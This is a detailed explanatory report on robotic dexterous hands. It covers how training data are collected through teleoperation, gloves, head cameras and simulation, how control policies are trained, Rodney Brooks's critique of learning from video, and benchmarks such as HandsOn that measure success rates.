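The team also compared ways of controlling the hand. One operator practised with each for ten minutes, then tried to twist off a cap and pick up tea with tweezers. A MANUS glove with retargeting worked for the cap but succeeded much less often with the tweezers, which require a precise pinch. The lever device did better than both the glove and a headset. This is weak evidence at best, because there was only one operator, who may have been more used to some devices than others.

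RealDexUMI recordings can be used with different robot arms, because the policy describes the hand's movement relative to its current position. The same policy put a cube in a drawer in 75% to 85% of attempts on three different arms. But the recordings only suit this six-motor hand. A hand with 20 active DoF would need 20 levers, which would be much harder to operate, and Xu and colleagues leave such hands for future work.

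DEXOP, a device from 2025, has a different solution. According to Pei, the operator wears a frame whose joints connect mechanically to a motorless robot hand. When the operator bends a finger, the linkage bends the robot's finger and transmits the object's resistance back, so the operator feels the contact directly. DEXOP was 2.4 to 8 times as fast as teleoperation, depending on the task. Xu and colleagues list versions with 7 to 12 DoF, all weighing more than a kilogram. Since the hand has no motors, DEXOP records positions but no motor commands, the distinction that mattered so much in the RealDexUMI test.

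With *DexUMI* (2025), a person wears an exoskeleton that limits the fingers to movements the robot's hand can make. The wearer touches objects directly through it. Software then replaces the human hand in the video with the robot's. The operator doesn't have to carry a robot hand, but each model of robot hand needs its own exoskeleton, and errors in the edited images end up in the training data.

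### Gloves

Gloves restrict the wearer least. DexWild, a system by Tao and colleagues, has an electromagnetic glove with two cameras on the palm, a separate camera that tracks the wrist by following markers on the glove, and a small battery-powered computer. Ten untrained people used it in 93 places, including cafeterias and outdoor areas, to record 9,290 demonstrations of tasks such as using a spray bottle, arranging flowers and folding clothes. They worked about 4.6 times as fast as people using teleoperation and nearly as fast as with bare hands. At the measured rates, recording all the demonstrations would take 46 hours with gloves and 216 hours by teleoperation. This speed-up is not directly comparable with DEXOP's, because each team used its own teleoperation system and tasks.

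Tao and colleagues placed the palm cameras in the same positions on the robot as on the person and pointed them mainly at the surroundings, so that human and robot recordings would look alike. They retargeted the finger movements to the robot using fingertip positions.

Policies trained only on the glove recordings approached objects reliably but rarely completed a task, succeeding 7.3% of the time in places the glove wearers had visited. The team therefore added 1,395 teleoperated demonstrations. A policy trained only on these demonstrations succeeded 64.7% of the time in rooms from its training data, but 22.0% of the time in places that appeared in neither set of recordings. Mixing glove and robot data two to one in each training batch raised the success rate in these new places to 62.7%. The glove data mainly added variety, while the robot data trained the policy to carry out the movements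 with the robot's hand.

DexWild also records no touch data, and it contains few examples of how to recover from a mistake because people rarely fail at such simple tasks. A teleoperated robot makes mistakes often enough to provide such examples.

Wuji's glove is meant to solve both of Pan's data problems by recording movement and touch together. MYBOTSHOP's *Wuji Glove* lists 534 active pressure points and five electromagnetic receivers, each read 120 times a second. The receivers give the position and orientation of the fingers. If each fingertip has one, its six numbers (three for position and three for orientation) are enough in principle to calculate the four joint angles of a finger of known length. A motion sensor also records acceleration and rotation 1,000 times a second.

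The glove reports pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who needs newtons has to calibrate it. The specifications do not mention sideways force. *Wuji Hand & Wuji Glove* (Huang, 2026) also presents the glove as a teleoperation device for Wuji's 20-DoF hand, so a laboratory can use the same glove with or without a robot.

Glove prices vary widely. Pei gives $5,000 to $6,300 for a pair of electromagnetic research gloves and up to $9,700 with touch feedback. Edinburgh Innovations' *Sensor gloves could help robots get to grips with human tasks* (2026) describes a research glove that senses how the fingers bend and spread and costs about £50 to make. The US firm Sunday uses $200 gloves shaped to match its robot's hand and reports about ten million recordings by more than 2,000 people. For companies that want thousands of people to record at once, matching the glove to the robot and keeping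 it cheap may be more useful than precision.

### Egocentric video

Egocentric video is the least demanding method for the person being recorded, who does a task as usual while wearing a head-mounted camera. *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems* (Li, 2026) reports that Orbbec, a Shenzhen maker of 3D cameras, has been releasing more head-worn recorders for this purpose. Industry estimates put the cost in China at 100 to 200 yuan (about $15 to $30) an hour, a fifth of the cost of teleoperation.

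To turn such a video into training data, software first estimates the hand's pose in each frame and corrects for the movement of the wearer's head. Retargeting then converts the finger positions into joint angles. Many systems also replace the human hand in the image with a picture of the robot's, and some replay the motion in a physics simulator to repair impossible contacts. Errors add up across these steps. Pei considers the main weakness to be tracking the hand through space while the camera moves, because a wrong wrist position puts every fingertip in the wrong place.

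In tests of one such system, EgoEngine, a policy trained directly on human video succeeded in 3% of attempts. Adding converted robot movements raised the success rate to 43%, and using the full system raised it to 51%. An image generator can draw a robot hand in a grasp that the real hand cannot form, so the developer still has to check that the movements are possible.

RynnVLA-Latent, by Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba and in Hong Kong, labels video without estimating hand poses. The software compares two frames a fraction of a second apart and compresses the change between them into a list of numbers, while trying to separate the movement of objects from that of the camera. The researchers labelled 30,100 hours of human, robot and simulated video this way. Their policy first learns to predict these numbers, then learns real motor commands from robot demonstrations. The method reduces the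 need for teleoperation but does not remove it.

The largest egocentric collections are much bigger than the teleoperated ones. Pei gives these sizes:

| Collection | Recording method | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RealDexUMI | Worn robot hand | Over 100 |
| TouchScale | Touch gloves and cameras | 500 |
| EgoDex | Apple headset | 829 |
| AgiBot World | Teleoperation | 2,976 |
| EgoScale | Head cameras | 20,854 |
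| Generalist (US) | Worn two-finger pincers | Over 500,000 |

The last figure comes from press reports, and recordings made with pincers contain little about how to use five fingers. Hours are also a poor measure, because an hour of carrying boxes involves far less finger movement than an hour of sewing.

### Simulation

In a simulator, software calculates how the hand and the object move, so it can record everything exactly, including contact forces that no real sensor measures. Once a developer has built the scene, another hour of data takes only computing time. Developers use simulators mainly for training by trial and error, as 54 of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey do. They also use simulators to produce more data from existing recordings. The program DexMimicGen, for example, turns a few human demonstrations into many simulated two-handed movements.

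The scenes can come from real places. In October 2026, the Chinese sensor maker Hesai launched Kosmo One, a camera that scans rooms and shops into 3D models for robot training.

The weak point of simulation is contact, which simulators only approximate, so a simulated fingertip can sink slightly into the object it is holding. A project that generated two-handed grasps rejected any with more than 1.5 mm of total overlap, and overlap was still the main reason that grasps failed. Abuelsamen cites a study of contact calculations that found every existing method sacrifices accuracy, robustness or efficiency. Soft materials, such as a shirt that a robot has to button, are even harder to simulate. Of the methods that Abuelsamen names, only one is about handling deformable objects.

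Partly for these reasons, researchers have been moving towards demonstrations. In 2023, 13 of the papers in the survey used simulation for training and four used demonstrations. In 2025, 22 of 34 used demonstrations. Pei sees simulation as a way to amplify real contact data, not to replace it.

A real robot can sometimes collect data without a person. AutoDex, surrounded by 20 cameras, grasps objects, checks the result and resets the scene. It works 4.8 times as fast as teleoperation and had recorded 3,593 grasps by June 2026. But a robot can only reset simple tasks. It could put a block back on a table, but not thread a needle and then unthread it for the next attempt.

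### China's data centres

China has built large centres where workers steer robots through the same tasks repeatedly. The best-known dataset from such a centre is AgiBot World, which the robot maker AgiBot released in 2025. Workers used virtual-reality equipment to control 100 robots, some with six-DoF hands and others with grippers. Pei reports more than a million recorded movements totalling 2,976 hours, or less than 11 seconds each. Zhao and colleagues list 2,342 hours for the dataset's Beta version but only 141,959 recordings, about a minute each. The larger number probably includes each step of a task as a separate recording.

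At the Humanoid Robot Data Training Center in Shijingshan, in western Beijing, Li saw dozens of robots learning to pick up objects quickly and steadily. They had to judge an object's distance and angle and control the force of their fingers. LinkerBot has its own training laboratory. The company used to write rules for each task by hand. In CCTV+'s *China's Linkerbot unveils AI-powered hands to advance humanoid robot deployment* (2026), co-founder Cao Gang says it now decides what data it needs to teach a task and then collects them.

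At the estimated hourly rates, recording AgiBot World's 2,976 hours again would cost 1.5 to 3 million yuan, or about $220,000 to $440,000. A large company can easily afford that, but the industry thinks it needs far more data. One provincial data bureau estimated that China has about 500,000 hours of usable recordings of real interaction, while companies need tens of millions. Recording ten million hours by teleoperation would cost 5 to 10 billion yuan and would take 50 years at a centre with 100 robots, each recording for eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

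Chinese firms are therefore using gloves and head cameras, as well as robots, to collect data. PsiBot records people wearing touch-sensing exoskeleton gloves and aims to collect a million hours of recordings. PaXini, which makes magnetic touch sensors, runs several collection sites and an online marketplace for the data. In January 2026, a provincial data exchange handled its first sale of a robot training dataset, which contained video, joint angles and torques.

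Buyers in such a market need a way to judge quality before they pay. China's first quality standard for these datasets took effect on 1 November 2026. It covers completeness, consistency, diversity, authenticity, usability, utility, extensibility and security. The standard should help expose missing files or mislabelled tasks, but it may not show whether the data will produce a capable robot. Pei cites a study which found that quality measures that detected bad demonstrations did not necessarily lead to better policies. The surest test is to train a policy on the data, which a buyer can usually do only after paying.

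### The people who make the recordings

Reports on the Chinese centres concentrate on the robots. Li's article describes what the robots in Shijingshan practise but not the pay, hours or training of the people who work with them. The work is repetitive because a control policy may need hundreds of demonstrations of one small task.

More is known about people who film themselves at home for data companies. Pei cites reports of pay from about $1 to $15 an hour, depending on the region. Companies typically pay only for the video they accept, so workers aren't paid for footage rejected because of a badly placed camera or a failed recording. If a company pays $5 an hour and accepts 85% of the footage, the worker earns $4.25 for each hour filmed, and less for each hour worked if preparation is unpaid.

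These recordings also raise privacy problems that a data centre largely avoids. A head camera films the inside of a home, including letters on a table, medicine on a shelf and the habits of everyone who lives there. Blurring faces leaves most of this visible. Some collectors told reporters they were unsure how companies stored their videos or who else received them. Pei recommends that, before recording starts, companies arrange to obtain informed consent, remove identifying details and delete data. Chinese public research institutes have proposed similar measures for factory data, including a traceable record of each transfer.

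## How hands learn to manipulate objects

A policy is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the policy outputs good joint targets. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the results of the policy's own attempts, while in imitation learning it compares the policy's commands with a person's.

### Trial and error in simulation

Researchers call the score a reward, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

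J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. To teach a hand to turn a block in its palm, a developer might award one point for every degree the block turns towards its target, 50 for reaching it and minus 200 for dropping it. At first the fingers move at random. Occasionally a movement turns the block the right way, and training makes that movement more likely. This takes a huge number of attempts, so developers run thousands of simulated hands at once.

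Choosing rewards takes skill, and language models have become good at it. Pei cites Eureka, a program in which a language model writes and revises the reward. Its rewards beat those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments.

Transferring the policy from the simulator to a real hand is harder. A policy trained only on blocks with one coefficient of friction may drop a slightly smoother one. OpenAI addressed this with domain randomisation in Dactyl, a 2018 project in which a Shadow hand turned a block in its palm. The simulator varied properties such as friction and weight between attempts, so the policy had to learn movements that worked across the whole range. If the range is wide enough, it includes the conditions the real hand meets. OpenAI used the same approach for the Rubik's Cube a year later. In Dactyl, a block counted as turned when it was within 0.4 radians (about 23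 degrees) of the target, and Abuelsamen finds that later projects kept or tightened this tolerance. An error of 23 degrees is too large for tasks such as putting a key into a lock.

Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey, 23 use a teacher and a student. Developers first train the teacher, a policy that receives the object's exact position, speed, weight and friction from the simulator. No real robot can measure all of these, so the teacher works only in simulation. Developers then train the student, the policy that will run on the robot, to match the teacher's commands using only what a robot can sense, usually camera images and joint angles.

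Some policies need very little information. One, HORA, was trained only on simulated cylinders but rotated dozens of real objects using only readings from the hand's joints. It inferred each object's properties from how the fingers moved.

Grasping also transfers well from simulation to real hands. Pei cites a policy that succeeded with 97.0% of nearly 248,000 simulated objects and 94.6% of 512 real ones. But a policy that learned in simulation to grasp by touch alone succeeded in only 27% of real attempts, because simulators reproduce touch sensors poorly.

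Success rates are hard to compare because papers define success differently. One paper in Abuelsamen's survey counts a grasp as successful if the object stays 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. Researchers have largely stopped studying block turning and similar tasks, which appeared in 8 of the survey's 11 papers from 2022 but only 3 of 34 from 2025. Pei sees little industrial demand for these tasks.

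### Imitating demonstrations

The simplest way to train a policy to imitate demonstrations is to minimise the average squared difference between its commands and the operator's. This fails when people do a task in more than one way. If half the operators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, the policy with the smallest average error goes straight ahead and knocks the cup over.

Many current policies avoid this with flow matching. During training, the program mixes a recorded movement a₁ with random numbers a₀:

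a_u = (1 − u) × a₀ + u × a₁

where u runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network sees the mixture and the camera images, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, a₁ − a₀. To act, the policy starts from fresh random numbers and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Some starting points lead to the left of the cup and others to the right, but few lead into it.

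Small errors also accumulate, because each one takes the hand a little further from the situations in the recordings and makes the policy's next command less reliable. If every command had a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, a task of 300 commands would succeed 5% of the time. Developers therefore have the policy output a chunk of commands at once. With chunks of 30, the task needs ten decisions, and if each still had a 1% chance of failure, the success rate would be 90%. But the hand follows the chunk even if the object starts to slip.

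A policy trained by imitation also has the limits of its demonstrators, but practice with rewards can take it further. Pei cites one system that reached 96.3% on eight real tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of practice on the robot. Nearly all such results come from grippers, though, and a hand with 20 motors would wear out faster during practice.

### EgoScale

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model that connects pictures with words, so it can find "the small red cap" without a demonstration for every cap. Developers attach a second network, the action expert, which generates chunks of movement. But pictures and text from the web contain little about how to move a hand with 20 joints, and in one simulated benchmark that Pei cites, web pretraining did not help models generalise with such hands. Many developers therefore now train the model on human movement before adapting it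 to a robot.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026), a project led by the chipmaker Nvidia, did this in three stages. The first stage trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of egocentric video from homes, shops, workshops and other places. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand, and retargeting converted them into joint angles for the 22-DoF Sharpa hand. The VLA learned to predict these angles and wrist movement.

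The second stage used a much smaller dataset covering 344 tabletop tasks, with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. People and the robot did similar tasks, with cameras in matching positions. In the third stage, the team trained the policy on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four test tasks: separating a card from a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The fifth test task, rolling up a shirt, needed only 20 demonstrations.

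To measure the effect of the video, Zheng and colleagues pretrained versions of the model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of footage and skipped the second stage. Average task completion on the real robot rose with the amount of video, from 0.30 to 0.71. This score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate. In the bottle task, grasping the bottle earns 0.1 and turning the cap at least three times earns 0.5, so a robot can score 0.6 without removing the cap.

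The error in predicting the movements of people in new videos fell steadily as well:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces the error no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. Zheng and colleagues found no sign of saturation, but the line would reach zero at about three million hours, so it must flatten before then.

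After training the policy on 20,000 hours of video and then on the small aligned set, which included four hours of robot data, the team gave it a single robot demonstration of a new task and 100 human ones for each object. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. The paper calls these success rates, although its appendix describes partial-credit scoring. Policies that had skipped either the video or the aligned set failed.

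Versions of the policy pretrained on wrist movement alone, without finger movement, did poorly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Some of what the policy learned also carried over to a very different hand, the three-fingered, 7-DoF one on Unitree's G1 humanoid. When the aligned stage included some G1 recordings, pretraining on human data raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both test tasks.

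### Liber-0 and the value of a glove

EgoScale estimated finger positions from video, while the company LiberAI measured them with a 131-gram, skin-coloured glove, along with one camera on the head and two on the wrists. LiberAI's model, Liber-0, learned from more than 2.2 million hours of human activity, most of it web video. Pei reports the results from the company's blog post. A version pretrained on 2 million hours of web video scored 64.6 points at picking things up and putting them down, and 51.2 at other tasks. A version pretrained on only 10,000 hours of glove data scored higher on both after the same training on robot data.

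One hour of glove data was therefore at least as useful as 200 hours of web video in this test. But the glove recordings also used the same camera positions as the robot, so measuring the fingers may explain only part of the advantage. *LaST-HD* (2026) compared gloves with bare hands more closely. Policies trained on 60 glove demonstrations succeeded in 73% of attempts, and those trained on 60 camera recordings of bare hands in 63%. Putting the wrist camera at the palm instead of near the gap between thumb and index finger lowered the glove result to 67%, a loss more than half as large as the gain from using gloves.

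LiberAI also found that glove data could replace most of the robot data. Glove data plus a quarter of the robot demonstrations scored 75.6, compared with 72.8 for all the robot demonstrations alone. For skills that appeared only in the glove recordings, the score rose from 2.2 to 47.5. With the same amount of glove data, recording a more varied group of people raised the score from 12.7 to 40.1.

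The company's most relevant finding for hand makers is that, with the same glove data, its human-like robot scored 28.3 points more than a conventional arm. The robot's slim forearm, its wrist that moves in three directions and its cameras placed as on a person may also have contributed, so the result does not show how much a human-like hand helps. Sunday, the maker of $200 data gloves, goes further, saying that data do not transfer at all unless the robot's hand matches the human one. EgoScale's results with three fingers contradict that, although the G1 needed some recordings of its own.

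LiberAI has not released its model or code, and it ran only three to ten trials per task in most comparisons. Its scores also include partial credit. In a stricter test of 60 tasks without task-specific training, Liber-0 succeeded in 36.0% of 600 attempts, and in only 10.5% of attempts at tasks with several steps.

### From a Wuji hand to an Inspire hand

A company that changes hand suppliers would like to keep the skills its robots have learned. *Transferring Contact, Not Just Motion* (Atar, Huang and Yip, June 2026) proposed a common format for two very different hands, the Wuji Hand with 20 active DoF and an Inspire hand with six.

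The policy outputs 15 numbers that describe the posture of a human hand, and retargeting converts them into joint angles for each robot hand. Converting forces takes more preparation because each hand's motors report effort in different units. Atar and colleagues tied each fingertip to a precise force sensor with a string, moved the joints through their range, and trained small networks to convert the motor signals into torques, so the method needs no touch sensors.

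The torques also show roughly where an object is pressing. A push on the segment nearest the palm loads only the first joint, while a push on the fingertip loads all of them. The policy therefore receives the average joint number, weighted by torque:

c = Σ j|τⱼ| ÷ Σ|τⱼ|

where j counts the joints from the palm outwards. If three joints carry 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 Nm, c is 1.67. If only the first joint carries any load, c is 1.

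During training, the team randomly hid parts of the camera images, and sometimes a whole camera's view, so that the policy would learn to rely on force when the fingers blocked the cameras. They had a G1 humanoid pick up ten objects: three toy fruits, a marker, an ice-cream scoop, tongs, stacked cups, a soft cookie, a brioche bun and an egg. An operator recorded 50 demonstrations with each hand, including a Wuji Hand with two fingers disabled. The robot made ten attempts per object with each hand, except that the three-fingered Wuji did not try the bun.

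| Hand | Standard policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspire | 54% | 84% |
| Wuji | 48% | 79% |
| Wuji with three fingers | 29% | 51% |
| Average | 44% | 71% |

Success improved most with the thin marker, rising from two in ten attempts to all ten for the Inspire hand and from one to nine for the Wuji Hand. The cookie remained difficult, and the three-fingered hand crumbled it every time. When the team retrained the new policy without force information, its success with the rigid objects fell from 75% to 48%, so that information mattered. The role of hiding the images is less clear, because the main text treats the standard policy as having no force information, while the appendix gives the hidden images as the only difference in design.

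This is a weaker form of transfer than the paper's title suggests. Each hand had its own demonstrations, so the test does not show that an Inspire hand can perform a task demonstrated only on a Wuji Hand. The "unseen" hand in a further test was a Wuji Hand set to 15 DoF. Without retraining, it succeeded in 60% to 70% of attempts with the fruits, scoop and cups, ten percentage points below the full hand in each case. A truly new hand would also need the string calibration for every finger.

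Other researchers have transferred grasps to new hands without new demonstrations. Pei cites a policy that was trained on four hands and then succeeded in 82% of grasps on three real robots. There is much less evidence that skills such as turning a screwdriver can be transferred this way. Another method, given about eight demonstrations on a new hand, came close to the result usually obtained with 72. Requiring a few demonstrations may be a more realistic goal than requiring none for a company changing suppliers.

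### A slow planner and a fast contact layer

Large models are slow for work that involves contact. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot movement together, updates seven times a second. The slipping object in the earlier friction example would fall almost 6 cm between updates. At 200 updates a second, it would fall less than a tenth of a millimetre.

Developers therefore divide control into three layers. A large model processes the instruction and the scene and selects the next action, at most a few times a second. A smaller network converts that action into joint targets, perhaps 100 or 200 times a second. The fastest layer adjusts the motors 500 to 1,000 times a second, using readings from the joints and often from touch sensors.

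Helix 02, by the US humanoid maker Figure, has all three layers. The middle one sets targets for every joint, including the fingers, 200 times a second. The fastest updates 1,000 times a second and has only 10 million parameters, but it controls the whole body, including balance, and is not specific to touch. The Chinese firm AGILINK and Sharpa, which makes the Wave hand, use layers specifically for contact. The research system T-Rex combines a slow network for movement with a fast one for touch, and Pei reports an improvement of more than 30% across 12 contact-rich tasks.

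A contact layer can be quite simple. While a hand is grasping, the main part of Atar and colleagues' controller works like this:

joint command = planned angle − k × max(|torque| − target torque, 0)

A larger joint angle closes the finger further, and k sets how strongly the controller reacts. The finger opens a little if the torque exceeds its target and otherwise follows the plan. A faulty force reading can therefore make the hand drop an egg but cannot make it squeeze harder than planned. While the hand carries the object, a second controller tightens the grip as the arm accelerates, and a third opens the fingers when a person pulls on the object.

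The division between the policy and the controllers matters a great deal in that system, because the policy plans 150 commands at a time and carries out 149 before planning again. If the commands run at 20 a second, the rate the team used for calibration, each plan lasts more than seven seconds. The policy could then hardly respond to a slip, so the controllers would have to. This also makes it harder to explain why removing force information from the policy hurt performance so much.

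A high update rate does not guarantee a quick reaction. If a sensor reading takes 50 milliseconds to reach the controller, the controller acts on old information even if it updates a thousand times a second. No one yet knows where contact control works best. Pei found no public system that combines a pretrained VLA with a learned touch layer on a hand with 20 or more DoF and tests how the VLA and the touch layer should communicate.

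### Brooks's argument

In autumn 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that most of this effort would fail. Brooks has built robots for decades, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

He argues that humanoids must be as good with their hands as people are, because companies promise that the robots will take over human jobs without changes to the workplace. To teach them this skill, Figure and Tesla planned to train them on videos of people at work, which don't record force or touch.

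Supporters of this plan point to the success of learning from raw data in speech, images and language. Brooks replies that the data were not raw, because engineers split sound into frequency bands before giving it to a network, built image networks to recognise a cat anywhere in the picture, and cut text into meaningful pieces. Much of this preparation came from technology for sending speech, pictures and writing to other people. No such technology exists for touch, so nobody knows how to prepare touch data for learning.

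Yet people depend on touch. Brooks describes an experiment from the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With anaesthetised fingertips, the same person fumbled and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that video is the wrong data for training robots to handle objects. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. They learn a policy, which maps what the robot senses now to what it does next, but in his view people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

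EgoScale is the strongest evidence against the claim about video. Its policy had no touch input at any stage, yet it got better at separating cards and using a syringe as the amount of video grew. Sharma and colleagues found a second benefit by using 32,041 hours of video to train only the part of a policy that processes images. It learned to match each picture with the hand movement that followed. On six tasks with Sharpa hands, the policy averaged 76%, compared with 43% for the best of eight other image networks. However, an extra lamp cut its average on three of the tasks from 81% to 51%.

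Both policies also needed teleoperated demonstrations, usually 100 to 200 per task, so neither result shows that video is enough. The demonstrations include the operator's commands as well as the fingers' positions, and may therefore have supplied some of the information about force that video lacks.

Experiments support Brooks on tasks that can't be judged from camera images, such as inserting a plug or closing a zipper. Robots succeeded at these far less often without touch. But even without touch, the robot hand that operators wore while recording succeeded in most attempts at its eight tasks, and the person in the match experiment eventually lit the match. Touch makes many tasks faster and more reliable, but fewer require it.

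A reader of Brooks's essay made a similar point, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. That is a fair reply to companies that promise their robots will do every human job, but it does not show that a robot without touch would be useless. The premise that a humanoid must match people before it is worth buying is a judgement about the market, which experiments with hands cannot settle.

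Brooks's point about preparing the data has held up best. In the LingBot-Touch tests, raw touch readings sometimes made policies worse, while readings in a shared format helped much more. The claim that nobody can record and store touch is no longer true, as the TouchScale gloves show.

Brooks's doubt about what robots learn has also held up, because layered control comes close to the alternative he describes, in which the robot uses touch to adjust its plan as it moves. He saw promising work of this kind in university laboratories, and he told one reader that he was arguing only against training with ordinary cameras alone. A company that adds touch gloves and a contact layer is no longer doing what he criticised. His forecast of more than ten years is harder to judge, since it would be wrong only if someone made a profit from such robots before the autumn of 2035.

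## What the hands can do, and how long they last

A hand at a trade show may be replaying recorded movements, controlled by a hidden operator or running a policy, and the audience usually can't tell which. Even a robot that acts by itself may have failed at the same task repeatedly earlier that day. Repeated laboratory trials are better evidence because researchers count the failures. Paid work is a harder test because customers also care how fast the robot is and how often it breaks.

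### Trade shows and remote control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, a humanoid with hands by AGILINK twisted a balloon into a dog (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot shows off dexterous hands at World AI Conference*, 2026). This took a gentle grip and good coordination between the hands, because the fingers have to pinch the balloon closed without bursting it and hold each twist until the next one locks it in place. Xinhua did not report whether a person was controlling the robot or how many balloons burst. Balloons from the same packet are much alike, so a fixed sequence of movements might be enough, as it was when the Torch-Hand threaded a needle.

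The hands that Xinhua showed at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August also welded cars and sorted packages. Xinhua again did not say whether people were controlling them. Detecting the feather on the palm required no control, because it tested only the sensors.

In *Hands off! Do robots do it all by themselves?* (2026), the state-owned newspaper China Daily introduces a video of robots with dexterous hands that it says "take on every tough challenge without human intervention". The accompanying text does not include the robots' names or the number of attempts. Even without a remote control, a robot can depend on people to arrange the objects beforehand and rescue it when it gets stuck.

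Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, use a scene arranged to avoid difficulties, or be edited to make the robot look faster. A live show can't be edited, but its scene can still be arranged to avoid difficulties.

By November, exhibitors were staging more practical tasks. At an import fair in Shanghai, one humanoid photographed visitors with an instant camera and handed them the prints, while another made tea. At an industrial fair, AgiBot's robots plugged in optical modules and fitted valves into cylinder heads at mock workstations. Caijing's *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米* (2026) describes these displays but says some smooth performances depend on a tidy booth and a fixed script that engineers have adjusted many times. In a factory, a bin a few centimetres out of place or a reflection from a window can stop the same robot.

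Remote control is useful evidence when the audience knows about it. It shows what a hand can do when a person makes the decisions, which helps to separate the hand's faults from those of its policy. The evidence is much less clear when people help in unspecified ways. *Exit Stage Left* (The World of Chinese, 2026) reports that the home-cleaning service that sent a human cleaner with its robot, at 149 yuan (about $20) for three hours, also sent an engineer. A clean home after such a session would reveal little about how much of the work the robot did.

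### HandsOn

The most detailed recent test of policies for dexterous hands is *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), which used 66 tasks for two simulated robot arms with Wuji Hands. Each hand has 20 active joints. At least ten operators wearing motion-capture gloves controlled the simulated robot to record demonstrations of 50 of the tasks. The team trained eight policies on 18,000 selected demonstrations, about 56 hours in total. The policies received camera images and joint positions but no touch readings.

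Each policy then attempted each of the 50 tasks 100 times. The time limit was three times the 75th percentile of the human demonstrations' duration, so if three quarters of the demonstrations took ten seconds or less, the policy had 30 seconds. The best policy, OpenWAM, succeeded in 29.1% of attempts and the worst in 12.4%. OpenWAM succeeded at least half the time on only 11 of the 50 tasks.

| Kind of task | Example | Success, all eight policies |
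| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing or rolling without a grasp | Rolling a ball through a gate | 51% |
| Moving a hinged or sliding part | Opening a laptop | 43% |
| Picking up, moving and releasing | Putting a ball in a bowl | 35% |
| Working a button, trigger or knob | Clicking a mouse | 14% |
| Pouring or filling | Filling a cup | 13% |
| Turning an object in or between the hands | Changing the grip on a marker | 11% |
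| Using a tool on another object | Hammering a nail | 3% |
| Fitting parts together | Inserting a peg | 2% |

The hands did best at jobs that a two-jaw gripper can often do too. They did badly at in-hand manipulation and tool use, which are the main reasons to buy a hand with 20 joints.

A shortage of demonstrations does not explain the pattern, since the typical fitting task had slightly more than the typical pick-up task. Within a single task, however, more demonstrations helped a great deal. When Luo and colleagues trained one policy only on putting a ball in a bowl, its success rate rose from 7% with ten demonstrations to 83% with 438. For cutting with scissors, a similar increase in demonstrations raised success from 1% to 44%.

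Most of the failures came after the hand had reached the object. In one task, the robot has to slide a computer mouse onto its pad before clicking. It clicked too early in 443 of 800 attempts, in many cases before the mouse had moved, because the fingers that grip a mouse also rest on its buttons. In another, it has to turn two knobs and hold both at their targets. Both knobs reached their targets at some point in 219 of 800 attempts, but they were there at the same time in only 38, and only five attempts succeeded. The hand that reached its target first usually turned the knob too far instead of holding it in place while the other hand finished.

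Instructions also had little effect on some policies. When Luo and colleagues changed which ball the robot was told to pick up, two policies still headed for the original ball in 57% and 71% of the cases tested. Such a policy can score well when the instruction names the ball it would head for anyway.

The other 16 tasks tested whether the policies could handle new objects, combine skills or work with soft materials such as a towel. The eight policies had no demonstrations of these tasks, and each succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. The team also had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control the hands without any training on the demonstrations, pausing the simulation while it chose each movement. It succeeded in 5.2% of attempts at the first 50 tasks and 1.9% at the other 16, a higher rate than any trained policy's but only three successes in 160 attempts.

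People completed every task with the same simulated hands before the tests began. This supports Lepora's view that control is now a bigger problem than the mechanism, at least for these tasks. The demonstrations don't give a human success rate to compare with 29.1%, because the team chose which ones to keep. They also don't test heat, gear friction or wear, since a simulated hand can drop a hammer thousands of times without damage.

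It is not known how well results in the simulator match results on a real robot. Luo and colleagues filmed policies trained in the simulator controlling a real robot with the same arms and hands, but did not measure a success rate. They propose running the same tasks with the same scoring in both settings, but leave this for future work. Their comparison lists no real-robot evaluation for three other recent benchmarks, DexJoCo, DexVerse and Bench2Dex. The results for tasks involving tools and tight fits are probably the least certain, because these tasks depend most on contact, which simulators only approximate.

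### What a success rate can hide

OpenWAM's lead in HandsOn depends on the generous time limit. When Luo and colleagues counted only attempts completed within the 75th percentile of human time, OpenWAM's success rate fell from 29.1% to 8.3%. It dropped from first place to sixth, and another policy, π0.5, took the lead with 14.6%. A factory with a fixed line speed might choose a different policy from a laboratory that can wait.

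The figures can also leave out damage and human help. Suppose a robot moves 95 of 100 eggs into a carton. If ten of the 95 are cracked and an operator nudged the arm for another eight, the robot moved only 77 intact eggs by itself. A paper that defines success as "egg in carton" can still report 95%. Pei concludes that completing a task does not show that the robot did it correctly or is ready for use, and recommends also recording force, damage, human interventions and delays.

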